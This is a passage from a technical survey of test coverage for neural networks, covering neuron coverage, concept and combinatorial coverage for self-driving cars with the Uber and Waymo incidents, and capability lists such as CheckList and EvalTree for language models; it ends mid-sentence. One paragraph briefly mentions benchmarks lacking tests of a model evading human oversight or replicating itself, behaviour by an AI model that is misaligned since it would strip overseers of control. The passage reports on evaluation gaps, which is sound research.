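Even if each neuron stood for one feature, maximizing coverage could leave important cases untested. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single photograph of a vehicle and a stop sign covers both neurons, so generating an image of a stop sign on an empty road would not increase coverage. Concept coverage has the same weakness. In the first section's example, one image of a cyclist and a pedestrian passing roadworks on a foggy, rainy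 night would cover all six road-scene concepts.

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title might suggest. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage (NC) the objective of test generation, and they recommend that generators also aim for realistic inputs and varied outputs. However, they write, "We do not claim that NC is useless", and they stress that they found a lack of correlation, which does not settle what causes what.

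### Coverage as a measure of diversity

Defenders of these metrics use them instead to measure how diverse a test suite is. Yuanyuan Yuan, Qi Pang and Shuai Wang proposed Neural Coverage (NLC) for this purpose in 2023. It measures how widely the activations in each layer vary across the suite and how strongly the neurons vary together, and it has no threshold. To compare NLC with older metrics, they built suites that differed in diversity and checked whether the more diverse ones scored higher.

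Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reject that test because a more diverse suite need not have higher coverage. They also argue that NLC is not really a coverage metric, since adding tests can lower its value. Suppose a neuron's activations on two inputs are 10 and −10. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the first two inputs.

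Yuan and colleagues proposed ignoring any input that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. For example, four inputs might produce the values 10, −10, 5 and −5. If 10 and −10 come first, the other two inputs are ignored and the score is 100. If 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the score is 62.5. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the NLC of the same suite by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so it cannot be expressed as a percentage or used to decide when to stop testing. Metrics with thresholds avoid these problems because a covered neuron stays covered.

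### Transformer language models

Most of this work used image networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven metrics on language models built on the transformer, the architecture behind modern chatbots. The models had between 110 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Their first experiment adds the control that DeepGauge lacked. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. One version had small edits that changed the model's answer, such as misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne". The other had similar edits that left the answer unchanged. They then measured how much coverage each set of altered texts added to that of the originals.

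On average, the erroneous texts added only 0.32 percent more coverage than the harmless ones. For BERT-family models, which read text but do not generate it, harmless edits raised boundary coverage by 19.3 percentage points and erroneous ones by 19.8. The difference between erroneous and harmless texts was statistically reliable for several metrics but too small to be useful. Almost all the increase in coverage came from adding new inputs, whether or not the model failed on them.

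The metrics did better at tracking diversity. Ren and colleagues tested 11 metric settings on each of three models, for a total of 33 configurations. In one experiment, the most diverse suite had 5,000 separate texts, the least diverse had 5,000 near-copies of a small sample, and the middle one had a larger set of near-copies. Coverage ranked the three suites as expected in 26 of the 33 configurations. Another experiment compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from that class, and 5,000 texts split equally between two classes. Coverage ranked these correctly in 30 of the 33.

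These tests are easy, however. Both rankings include a step from a smaller suite to a larger one of the same kind, and a metric with a threshold will usually rise with size alone. A tester could also find near-copies by comparing the texts, or find a missing class by counting labels. A neuron metric would justify its extra computation only if it detected a lack of variety that these simpler checks miss.

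Coverage was somewhat useful for generating tests. Ren and colleagues made random edits to 1,000 texts, such as replacing words with synonyms or changing the tense, until they had 10,000 new ones. The models failed on 1,589 of these. In the version guided by coverage, the generator kept any edited text that raised coverage and edited it again. Basic neuron coverage increased the number of failures only to 1,604. Combining it with two boundary metrics produced 2,045 failures, 29 percent more than random editing, which raised the failure rate by 4.56 percentage points.

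The guided search took about 265 seconds of extra computation, which random editing did not get. The guided generator could also edit the same text several times, while the random one appears to have edited only the original texts. Heavier editing may itself cause more errors, so coverage may be only part of the reason the guided generator found more of them.

These results are compatible with those of Harel-Canada and colleagues, because the two generators used coverage differently. In the image experiments, coverage was part of the objective and competed with the search for failures. In the language experiments, it only determined which texts to edit again, and a failure counted whether or not it raised coverage. Neuron coverage may therefore be useful for guiding a search even though it is a poor objective. Researchers still use neuron metrics as a baseline for newer safety tests of language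 models.

### Why neurons are poor stand-ins for concepts

Pei and colleagues justified their metric by claiming that neurons extract features independently, although they acknowledged in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property. Harel-Canada and colleagues consider this the metric's basic flaw. They cite research that produced images of what activates individual neurons, including one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Neurons in deeper layers are more likely to have a single distinct meaning, but many still respond to unrelated things.

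One concept can also be spread over many neurons, and Pei and colleagues reported evidence of this from their own experiment. They ran pairs of digit images through a network with 268 neurons, of which each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. The network therefore distinguishes digits by a pattern across dozens of neurons, most of which are also active for other digits.

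A simplified network with two neurons shows why this matters for coverage:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | active | active |
| Car | active | inactive |
| Fox | inactive | active |

The network can tell cars, foxes and cats apart only by using both neurons. A test suite with only a car and a fox has 100 percent neuron coverage, and so does a suite with only a cat. The tester cannot tell from either score which animals or vehicles are missing.

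Counting patterns instead of neurons would distinguish the three images, but the number of patterns grows too fast. A network of n neurons, each either active or inactive, has 2^n possible patterns, so even the 268-neuron digit network has more than 10^80. Most would not correspond to anything a person could name, and many may be impossible for any real input to produce.

Neuron coverage can also miss important activations in language models. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over the whole text before applying a threshold, so a neuron that responds strongly to a single word in a long passage may appear inactive, even if that word makes the request dangerous.

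Sparse autoencoders try to separate neurons' mixed signals into features that each have one meaning. Engineers who test driving systems have taken a more direct approach. They list the conditions that matter and label each test with the ones it contains.

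## Lists of driving conditions written by engineers

Engineers can describe a driving scene by a few conditions, such as the weather, the time of day and the number of lanes, and then check which conditions their tests include. Each condition has a meaning that the engineers chose in advance. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, see this as an advantage over metrics based on a network's internal structure, such as neuron coverage. The technique for writing such a list comes from ordinary software testing and is much older than self-driving cars.

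### The category-partition method

*The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) describes how to turn a written specification into tests. The tester marks every phrase that describes how the program's behaviour depends on some characteristic of its input or surroundings. Each characteristic becomes an attribute, which Ostrand and Balcer call a category. The tester then divides each attribute into values that together include every possibility, and adds constraints to rule out combinations that make no sense. A tool combines the values into test descriptions.

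Their example is a command that finds a piece of text in a file. It has seven attributes, including the length of the text, whether it contains blanks and whether the file exists. One attribute has four values, five have three and one has two, which makes 4 × 3^5 × 2 = 1,944 combinations. Ostrand and Balcer cut this down in three steps:

| Step | Tests remaining |
|---|---|
| Combine all values | 1,944 |
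| Remove contradictions, such as an empty text that contains blanks | 678 |
| Test each of four error conditions only once | 125 |
| Test each of three unusual values only once | 40 |

Only the first cut follows from logic, while the other two depend on the tester's judgement that some values don't interact with the rest. For example, if the file doesn't exist, the tester expects the same error message whatever the text looks like.

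Ostrand and Balcer's method also assumes that one example of a value is as good as any other. Chen and colleagues measured how often a test that meets a goal also detects a given fault, which they call coupling. The assumption implies a coupling of 1 for any fault that affects the value. Testers of ordinary software can choose values that make this more plausible. For a sorting program, they might separate lists of length 0, 1, 2 to 100 and over 100, because programmers often make mistakes with empty and very short lists. If they know that the program reserves memory in blocks of 256, they can add a boundary at length 256.

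A team used the method on part of a programming environment with about 35,000 statements. They wrote specifications for 91 procedures, which produced 1,022 tests, and found 39 faults. An independent group then tested the same software and found 19 more faults in the implementation. The tests based on the list had found 39 of the 58 faults known by then, or 67 percent. They could have missed any of the other 19 because of a missing attribute, a combination that the testers had removed, or an unlucky choice of example.

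### From an operational design domain to a concept list

For a self-driving car, the nearest thing to a specification of the inputs is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the developer intends the car to drive itself. It may limit the types of road, the speed, the weather, the hours and the region. Engineers turn it into a concept list by choosing attributes and dividing each into values:

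| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog |
| Road | city street, country road, freeway |
| Pedestrian | none, at a crossing, outside a crossing |

Each value of an attribute is a concept, and every scene has exactly one value for each attribute. A person can serve as the concept detector by labeling photographs. In a simulator, the engineers set the conditions themselves, so they already know the labels. However, simulated fog may not affect a camera the way real fog does.

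A developer that restricts its cars to clear weather can remove rain and fog from the list, as long as the cars detect when rain starts and avoid driving in it.

Dividing an attribute into values is harder when testing a network than when testing a sorting program. The tester of a sorting program can look up the block size in the code, but no line in a network's code gives the brightness at which its behaviour changes. In the DeepXplore steering failure, the lighter and darker photographs would probably both count as "day, clear", so a suite with only the lighter one would cover both values and miss the failure. Engineers could divide daylight more finely, but they would have to guess where to put the boundaries.

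### Coverage of pairs and triples

Listing values separately misses combinations. A suite can include night scenes and scenes with a pedestrian outside a crossing without including a scene that has both. But testing every full combination is rarely possible. Ten attributes with three values each make 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. If each took an hour to find or stage, the work would take nearly seven years without a break.

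A compromise is to cover all combinations of a few attributes at a time. For a chosen number t, t-way coverage is the share of all combinations of values of any t attributes that appear together in at least one test. With n attributes of v values each, the number of combinations is:

```
number of t-way combinations = C(n, t) × v^t
```

C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes out of n. Ten attributes with three values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 9 combinations of values, for a total of 405. The same attributes form 120 groups of three, each with 27 combinations, for a total of 3,240. One scene has a value for every attribute, so it covers one combination for each of the 45 pairs.

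Three scenes are enough to cover every single value, provided that no two of them share one. The same three scenes leave most combinations untested:

| Coverage unit | Total | Covered by one scene | Covered by three scenes with no value in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single value | 30 | 10 | 30 (100%) |
| Pair | 405 | 45 | 135 (33%) |
| Triple | 3,240 | 120 | 360 (11%) |
| Full combination | 59,049 | 1 | 3 (0.005%) |

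Covering all pairs of values takes at least 9 scenes, since any two attributes have 9 combinations of values, and covering all triples takes at least 27. The number of scenes needed grows slowly as the list gets longer. An eleventh attribute would triple the number of full combinations to 177,147 but raise the number of pairs of values only from 405 to 495.

The usual reason for stopping at pairs or triples is that most software failures depend on the interaction of only a few parameters, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes. It is less clear that this holds for networks, which combine thousands of pixels. A suite that covers all pairs may well miss a failure that needs three particular conditions. For example, each scene contains 120 triples, so fifteen scenes can cover at most 1,800 of the 3,240 triples, or 56 percent.

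Random selection can also do well on this measure. If every value is equally likely and the attributes are independent, a random scene contains any given pair with probability 1/9. After 50 random scenes, the expected number of missing pairs is 405 × (8/9)^50, or about one. A careful plan could cover all the pairs with fewer scenes, but it might not be worth the effort if extra scenes are easy to produce.

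Conditions are far less evenly distributed in real driving. Suppose fog appears in 1 percent of scenes, a pedestrian outside a crossing appears in 1 percent, and the two are independent. Both appear together in one scene out of 10,000, so a random sample of 5,000 scenes has a 61 percent chance of containing no scene with both. A list of pairs is most useful here, because engineers can use it to identify scenes they need to look for and are unlikely to get from ordinary driving.

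### Weights and impossible combinations

A single foggy scene with a pedestrian is still very little evidence about how a car handles pedestrians in fog. Cheng and colleagues therefore let engineers give each value a weight. The weight of a combination is normally the product of the weights of its values, and it sets how many scenes the combination needs. Their metric, k-projection coverage, counts scenes only up to that number:

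```
                         sum of min(scenes containing the combination, its weight)
k-projection coverage =  ---------------------------------------------------------
                         sum of the weights
```

Both sums include every combination of values of k attributes that can occur. If all the weights are 1, the result is the same as t-way coverage with t = k.

Suppose night has a weight of 2, a pedestrian outside a crossing has a weight of 3, and day and "no pedestrian" each have a weight of 1. A suite of 16 scenes might look like this:

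| Combination | Scenes required | Scenes in the suite | Scenes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no pedestrian | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Day, pedestrian outside a crossing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Night, no pedestrian | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Night, pedestrian outside a crossing | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 7 |

Every pair appears at least once, so pair coverage without weights is 100 percent. With weights it is 7/12, or 58 percent, and the engineers can see that they need five more night scenes with a pedestrian. The nine extra scenes of an empty road by day do not increase coverage.

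The weights are the engineers' opinions, and because the weights of two values are multiplied to get the weight of the pair, the team cannot set the pair's weight separately. If the team wants more scenes of pedestrians at night but not of empty roads at night, raising the weight of night will increase the requirement for both. Cheng and colleagues also allow engineers to add the two weights or take the larger one, but the team still cannot set a pair's weight separately.

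Some combinations cannot occur. A car cannot drive in the second lane of a one-lane road, so leaving out that pair should not count against the test suite. Other impossible pairs are less obvious. If fog occurs only in the valley and the valley has no freeway, then fog on a freeway is impossible, even though no rule mentions the two together. To find such cases, software has to check whether each pair appears in at least one scene that obeys all the rules.

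That check is easier than calculating coverage of full combinations, which requires counting every scene that the rules permit. With 20 attributes of three values there are about 3.5 billion full combinations before applying any rules, but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper prints 10,260 for the triples, but 20 attributes form 1,140 groups of three, with 27 combinations each.)

Cheng and colleagues built a tool that repeatedly searches for the scene that would add the most coverage. They demonstrated it on a system that detects the car in front, using six attributes. Weather had three values, and the other five attributes, such as whether the road is straight or curved, had two each. These values make 96 full combinations and 70 pairs. One pair is impossible because it puts the car in the second lane of a one-lane road, and this also rules out 24 of the full combinations. Starting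 with five images, the tool proposed six more scenes, which a driving simulator produced. The 11 images covered all 69 possible pairs.

The demonstration shows that a team can reach full pair coverage with few images, which is evidence that the method is practical. It does not show that the method finds failures, because Cheng and colleagues did not report how the detector performed on the new images, or whether 11 randomly chosen scenes would have revealed as many mistakes.

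### Combinations missing from the training data

A learned system has a second set of data that testers can compare with the list. If engineers have the training data, they can look for combinations that appear in the tests but not in training. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* defines this idea as set difference coverage, using one data set as the reference for another:

```
                           t-way combinations in the test data but not in the training data
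set difference coverage =  ----------------------------------------------------------------
                           t-way combinations in the test data
```

Suppose the training data contains pedestrians by day and empty roads at night, and the test data contains pedestrians both by day and at night. Each value in the test data also occurs in the training data, so the difference for single values is 0. One of the two pairs in the test data, a pedestrian at night, does not occur in the training data, so the difference for pairs is 50 percent.

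In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues applied this approach to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They found that combinatorial coverage could help select test sets that are hard for a model, training sets that make it more robust, and data for adapting it to a new setting. Calculating coverage doesn't require access to the model, so the method suits a company that supplies data for someone else's network.

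A good result on handwritten digits is weak evidence for road scenes, which are very different. Digits have no weather or lanes, so the attributes have to be features of the data. Researchers have also applied t-way coverage to features that a generative model learned. A follow-up, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023), notes that the usefulness of combinatorial coverage depends heavily on the data set.

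Set difference coverage also cannot replace coverage of the list, because it does not measure how much of the operational design domain the tests include. A test suite copied from the training data has a difference of 0, and a suite consisting of one very unusual scene may have a difference of 100 percent. Engineers can use the two metrics together to separate pairs that need different work. If a pair is in the tests but not in the training data, they can measure how well the network performs on something new. If it is in neither, they have no evidence about it.

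### What aviation and road-vehicle guidance asks for

Structural coverage such as MC/DC reveals little about a network, so aviation regulators have turned to the data and the conditions it represents. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a framework called learning assurance, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes as the counterpart to development assurance for ordinary software. Developers must define an operational design domain for the part of the system that uses machine learning, and must use that domain to manage their data.

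EASA's two-year MLEAP project examined how developers could verify that a data set is complete and representative, and how they should handle corner cases. Completeness and representativeness can require different data. A representative set contains fog about as often as the aircraft or car will encounter it, so it may have no example of fog combined with another rare condition. A complete set needs that example, even though including it makes the combination look more common than it is. A developer may therefore need one set for estimating the overall failure rate and another for checking rare combinations.

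*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* notes that EASA specifies certain properties of the domain but gives developers no guidance on a format or method for defining it. Two teams could therefore follow the same objectives and report coverage figures that can't be compared.

The guidance is still changing. In its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, a news site, the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised machine learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation, and intends to extend it later to reinforcement learning and generative AI.

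ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard on failures of electrical and electronic systems, highly recommends dividing inputs into classes when deriving tests, as Cheng and colleagues point out. ISO 21448 (2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor performs poorly in low sun or the designers overlooked a situation. It calls for developers to test known hazardous scenarios and to look for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used to develop it.

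Two failures of self-driving cars illustrate how a list of known conditions can fall short.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

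Shortly before, the NTSB had released documents in which investigators wrote that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019). Jaywalking is the American term for crossing a road where or when the rules forbid it. The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, which left it unable to predict her path correctly, according to the investigators' account in Streetsblog (2019).

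If a team had written its concept list from such a design, the pedestrian attribute might have had two values, "none" and "at a crossing", and a suite with one scene of each would have scored 100 percent. Pair coverage would not have revealed the missing value, because it only combines values already on the list. With a third value, "outside a crossing", the same suite would have scored 67 percent, and the engineers would have seen what to test next.

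This is an omission in the design, and a list derived from the design is likely to repeat it. Ostrand and Balcer recommend that testers break down a specification independently of the designers, because a fresh view is more likely to reveal problems in it. For a car, the testers could also consult accident records or watch how people actually cross roads. Some statistical methods are meant to estimate how many conditions a list still lacks, but they cannot show which ones.

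Constraints can hide the same omission. An engineer might list "pedestrian on the road" and "no crossing" as separate values, then add a rule that the two never occur together because the law forbids it. That rule would remove the pair from the denominator, so the score could reach 100 percent without a test of the pair. A law against crossing there doesn't guarantee that pedestrians stay off the road, so a constraint should exclude only combinations that are physically impossible or that the operational design domain actually keeps out.

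A still photograph might not have exposed the fault even if the right concept had been on the list, because the problem developed over time as the software reclassified Herzberg and changed its prediction of her path. Single images could show whether a detector notices a person outside a crossing, but not whether the car keeps track of that person for several seconds. Cheng and colleagues mention attributes that describe changes over time as future work. A list for the whole driving system would need these attributes, with values such as "object changes direction" or "classification changes".

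The public evidence shows that the design lacked the concept. A complete list might still not have prevented the crash, because the engineers would also have had to collect suitable tests, recognize the wrong behaviour and fix it.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Roadworks and freeways are both obvious items for a list of driving conditions, but in 2026 cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly failed at roadworks on freeways.

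Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In six events on April 11 and 19, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

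Consider a list with three attributes: the type of road, whether there are roadworks, and whether there is another hazard nearby. Four scenes show how the different kinds of coverage would work:

| Scene | Road | Roadworks | Other hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | city street | no | no |
| 2 | city street | yes | yes |
| 3 | freeway | no | yes |
| 4 | freeway | yes | no |

Scenes 1 to 3 cover all six single values, so single-concept coverage is 100 percent even though no scene has roadworks on a freeway. Pair coverage shows this gap, because the scenes cover only 9 of the 12 pairs and roadworks on a freeway is one of the three missing.

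Scene 4 fills all three gaps and brings pair coverage to 100 percent. But the suite still has no freeway roadworks with another hazard nearby, the situation where the wrong priorities would matter. A pair would describe the problem if the cars failed to recognize construction zones on freeways, but the engineers would need a triple if the cars recognized the zone and drove into it to avoid something else. Waymo's wording is consistent with either cause or both.

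Another Waymo recall from 2026 also involved a combination of conditions. In a letter acknowledging it, NHTSA (2026) described software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. Engineers using a list with separate entries for water and road speed could have marked both as covered without testing them together.

In June, Waymo installed software intended to improve recognition of freeway construction zones and give them higher priority, and it changed its operations so that cars were less likely to enter planned closures. The cars returned to freeways on June 25, but the incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight events involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software again on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.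 Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

By then Waymo's engineers knew the combination of a freeway and roadworks well, and they had probably tested it. The autumn incidents are therefore hard to explain by a missing pair alone. "Freeway roadworks" includes closed ramps, single closed lanes, gaps between cones and many other layouts, and the differences between them may affect how the software drives. A successful test in one layout is weak evidence that the software can handle the others. The weighted example has the same weakness, since one night scene covered the pair but the engineers wanted six.

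On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction. Coverage alone cannot demonstrate good performance under these conditions. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. The equivalent for a concept list would be to delete every freeway combination from the denominator of the coverage score, which would remove the gap from the score without changing the driving software.

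The company also cites an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents in closed lanes. Cars can have a good average over many miles and still fail repeatedly in one uncommon combination of conditions.

The public record does not show whether better coverage would have caught the problem before April. The recall report describes incidents, causes and remedies, but not Waymo's concept list, its test scenes or their results. Waymo may have had no tests of freeway closures, or hundreds that the cars passed. The incident counts also don't show how many closures the cars handled correctly, so they can't be used to estimate how often a freeway closure test would have revealed the failure.

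## Lists of capabilities and requirements for language systems

Engineers can restrict a self-driving car to certain roads and weather, but people can type anything into a language system. Researchers have therefore listed either capabilities, such as handling negation, or requirements, meaning rules that the system or its output must follow. The CheckList method uses a list that researchers wrote, EvalTree builds its list from the tests themselves, and Prompt Coverage Adequacy takes its list from the task description.

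### The CheckList grid

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList for testing systems that process language. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities and whose columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as a place name, and checks that the answer stays the same.
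- A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline should not make the message seem more positive.

Invariance and directional tests can use unlabeled text, because the oracle only compares the system's answers to two versions of it.

The suggested list has ten capabilities, including vocabulary, names, time order, negation, fairness and robustness to typos. Ribeiro and colleagues call it a starting point and ask testers to add capabilities that matter for their task. This resembles the category-partition method, except that the capabilities come from general knowledge of language instead of a specification.

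This is part of the grid for Google's sentiment analysis system, which judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The figures are failure rates from 2019:

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names | 0.0% | 20.8% | no test |
| Negation | 76.4% | no test | no test |

The negation tests came from a template, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service") make 12 sentences, such as "I didn't love the food". All of them should count as negative. Google's system failed on 76.4 percent of the sentences that Ribeiro and colleagues generated this way.

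The system passed every simple test of names, but changing a place name altered its answer in 20.8 percent of cases. Testing names only in simple sentences would have missed this problem.

### Failures in commercial systems

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the same tests on sentiment systems sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
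| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Change of opinion over time ("I used to hate this airline, although now I like it") | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% |
| Different place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |

They chose tests with high failure rates for publication, so the table does not describe how the systems performed overall.

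About 18 percent of the examples in a standard sentiment benchmark contain negation, so the benchmark covers that concept well. They found that BERT, a research model, classified 91.5 percent of those examples correctly but failed on 84.8 percent of the test sentences with the negation at the end. A system can therefore get good results on a well-covered concept and still fail on a simple form of it.

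Newer models do better on sentiment. In *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), GPT-4o passed 84 to 88 percent of tests in this style without being given examples. But models still make errors on negation in other tasks. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues negated questions that models had answered correctly, producing questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" On average, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 40 percent. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate ranged from 39 to 68 percent across six sets of questions, so the rate on one set does not reliably predict the rate on another.

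### Using a list to direct human testers

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether CheckList helps people find bugs. In a five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment system came up with about 30 tests and had time to run about 20 of them. They found many bugs they hadn't known about, even though the product had many customers and the team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation.

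A more controlled study had 18 participants with experience in language processing. Each spent two hours testing a version of BERT that decides whether two questions ask the same thing. All were told to explore different capabilities. One group of six got no further help, another got the list of capabilities, and the third got the list and a tool for filling in templates. These are the averages per person:

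| | No list | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A bug here is a test that revealed a failure the participant considered worth fixing. People with the list found 2.5 times as many bugs as those without it, partly because they wrote 1.8 times as many tests and partly because a larger share of their tests found bugs (about 54 percent, compared with 38). The group without the list tested almost nothing beyond vocabulary, synonyms and typos, while the other groups together tried every capability on the list.

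The study is good evidence that a list changes what people test, but it did not test whether a coverage score predicts failures. That would have required comparing suites written under the same conditions and checking whether those covering more capabilities found more bugs. The list may have helped simply by giving people ideas, in which case the score might be of little use for comparing two suites that were both written with the list. Ribeiro and colleagues also noticed that people without the templates often missed bugs because their examples were too similar, even when they were testing the right capability.

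The later paper *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) separated concepts from bugs more clearly. It introduced Weaver, a tool that uses a language model to generate a tree of concepts for a topic and suggests which to explore. Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT could identify a writer's position on feminism and on climate change. They used Weaver to find concepts for one topic and only their own ideas for the other. A tool suggested test sentences for both.

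Participants identified 57.6 percent more concepts with Weaver, and these fell into 47.7 percent more distinct groups. But they found about 11 failing tests whether or not they used it. Yang and colleagues expect that Weaver users would find more failures in a longer session, as the others ran out of ideas. This is plausible, since participants had only 25 minutes for testing, but the study was too short to confirm it. Weaver's suggestions also steered participants away from some topics, such as women in science and technology, which its users rarely explored but others had thought of themselves.

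### EvalTree builds its list from the tests

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, start from an existing benchmark and work out which capabilities it tests. Their software has four steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each test item requires.
2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
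3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into between 2 and 10 groups, choosing the number that separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way until no further split is useful.
4. A language model names each group by summarizing the skills within it.

The result is a tree with the whole benchmark at the top and single items at the bottom. A model's accuracy can vary widely between branches. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1 percent on problems about combinations and arrangements but 49.1 percent on those that use trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships.

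The software flags weak branches using a binomial test, which calculates how likely a low score would be if the model's true accuracy equaled a threshold set by the user. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent and a model gets 8 of the 20 items in a branch right. A model with a true accuracy of 60 percent would score this low or lower 5.7 percent of the time, so the software does not flag the branch at the usual 5 percent cutoff. If the model gets 20 of 50 right, its accuracy is still 40 percent, but the probability drops to 0.3 percent and the software flags the branch.

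The software also checks the larger sub-branches. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, the software reports abstract algebra as the weakness instead of algebra as a whole. It does not correct for the number of branches it tests, so some may look weak by chance. However, accuracy in the flagged branches was generally also below the threshold on items that Zeng and colleagues had kept out of the analysis.

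A weak branch can also be a sign of a problem with the oracle. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. On a branch about ethical and inclusive communication, GPT-4 ranked well below some much weaker models. Zeng and colleagues found that the branch contained many toxic requests, and that voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

The tree cannot show what the benchmark lacks, because each branch consists of the benchmark's own test items. The benchmark therefore always covers 100 percent of its tree. A benchmark with no statistics problems, for example, has no statistics branch. The instructions for naming branches also tell the language model to summarize the skills "without going beyond them". *CRAFT* (2026) makes the units finer by clustering pairs of a prompt and one grading criterion, so a single legal question can count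 towards several capabilities, but those units also come from the tests.

A tree from one benchmark could help assess another, since any branches with no items from the second benchmark would reveal skills that only the first one tests. The tree can't reveal skills that only the second one tests, because the software assigns each new item to the nearest branch, however poor the match.

### Lists from outside the suite

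A list made independently of the benchmarks can reveal what they fail to test. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, took a list of capabilities and tendencies from the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act and used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to it. On average, 61.6 percent of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned hallucination and 31.2 percent unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously. The six benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and the finding does not cover the safety tests that developers run themselves.

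A developer's own rules can also serve as a list of requirements. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents 596 test prompts for 225 of the Model Spec's clauses, covering every section that applies to text-only conversations. The prompts average fewer than three per clause and represent simple everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view" and plan to add more prompts.

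### Prompt Coverage Adequacy

Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, apply the idea to code that a language model writes from a description. The coverage units are the requirements in the description, and the tests are ordinary software tests. One of their examples describes a function that takes two positive integers, n and m, and has three requirements:

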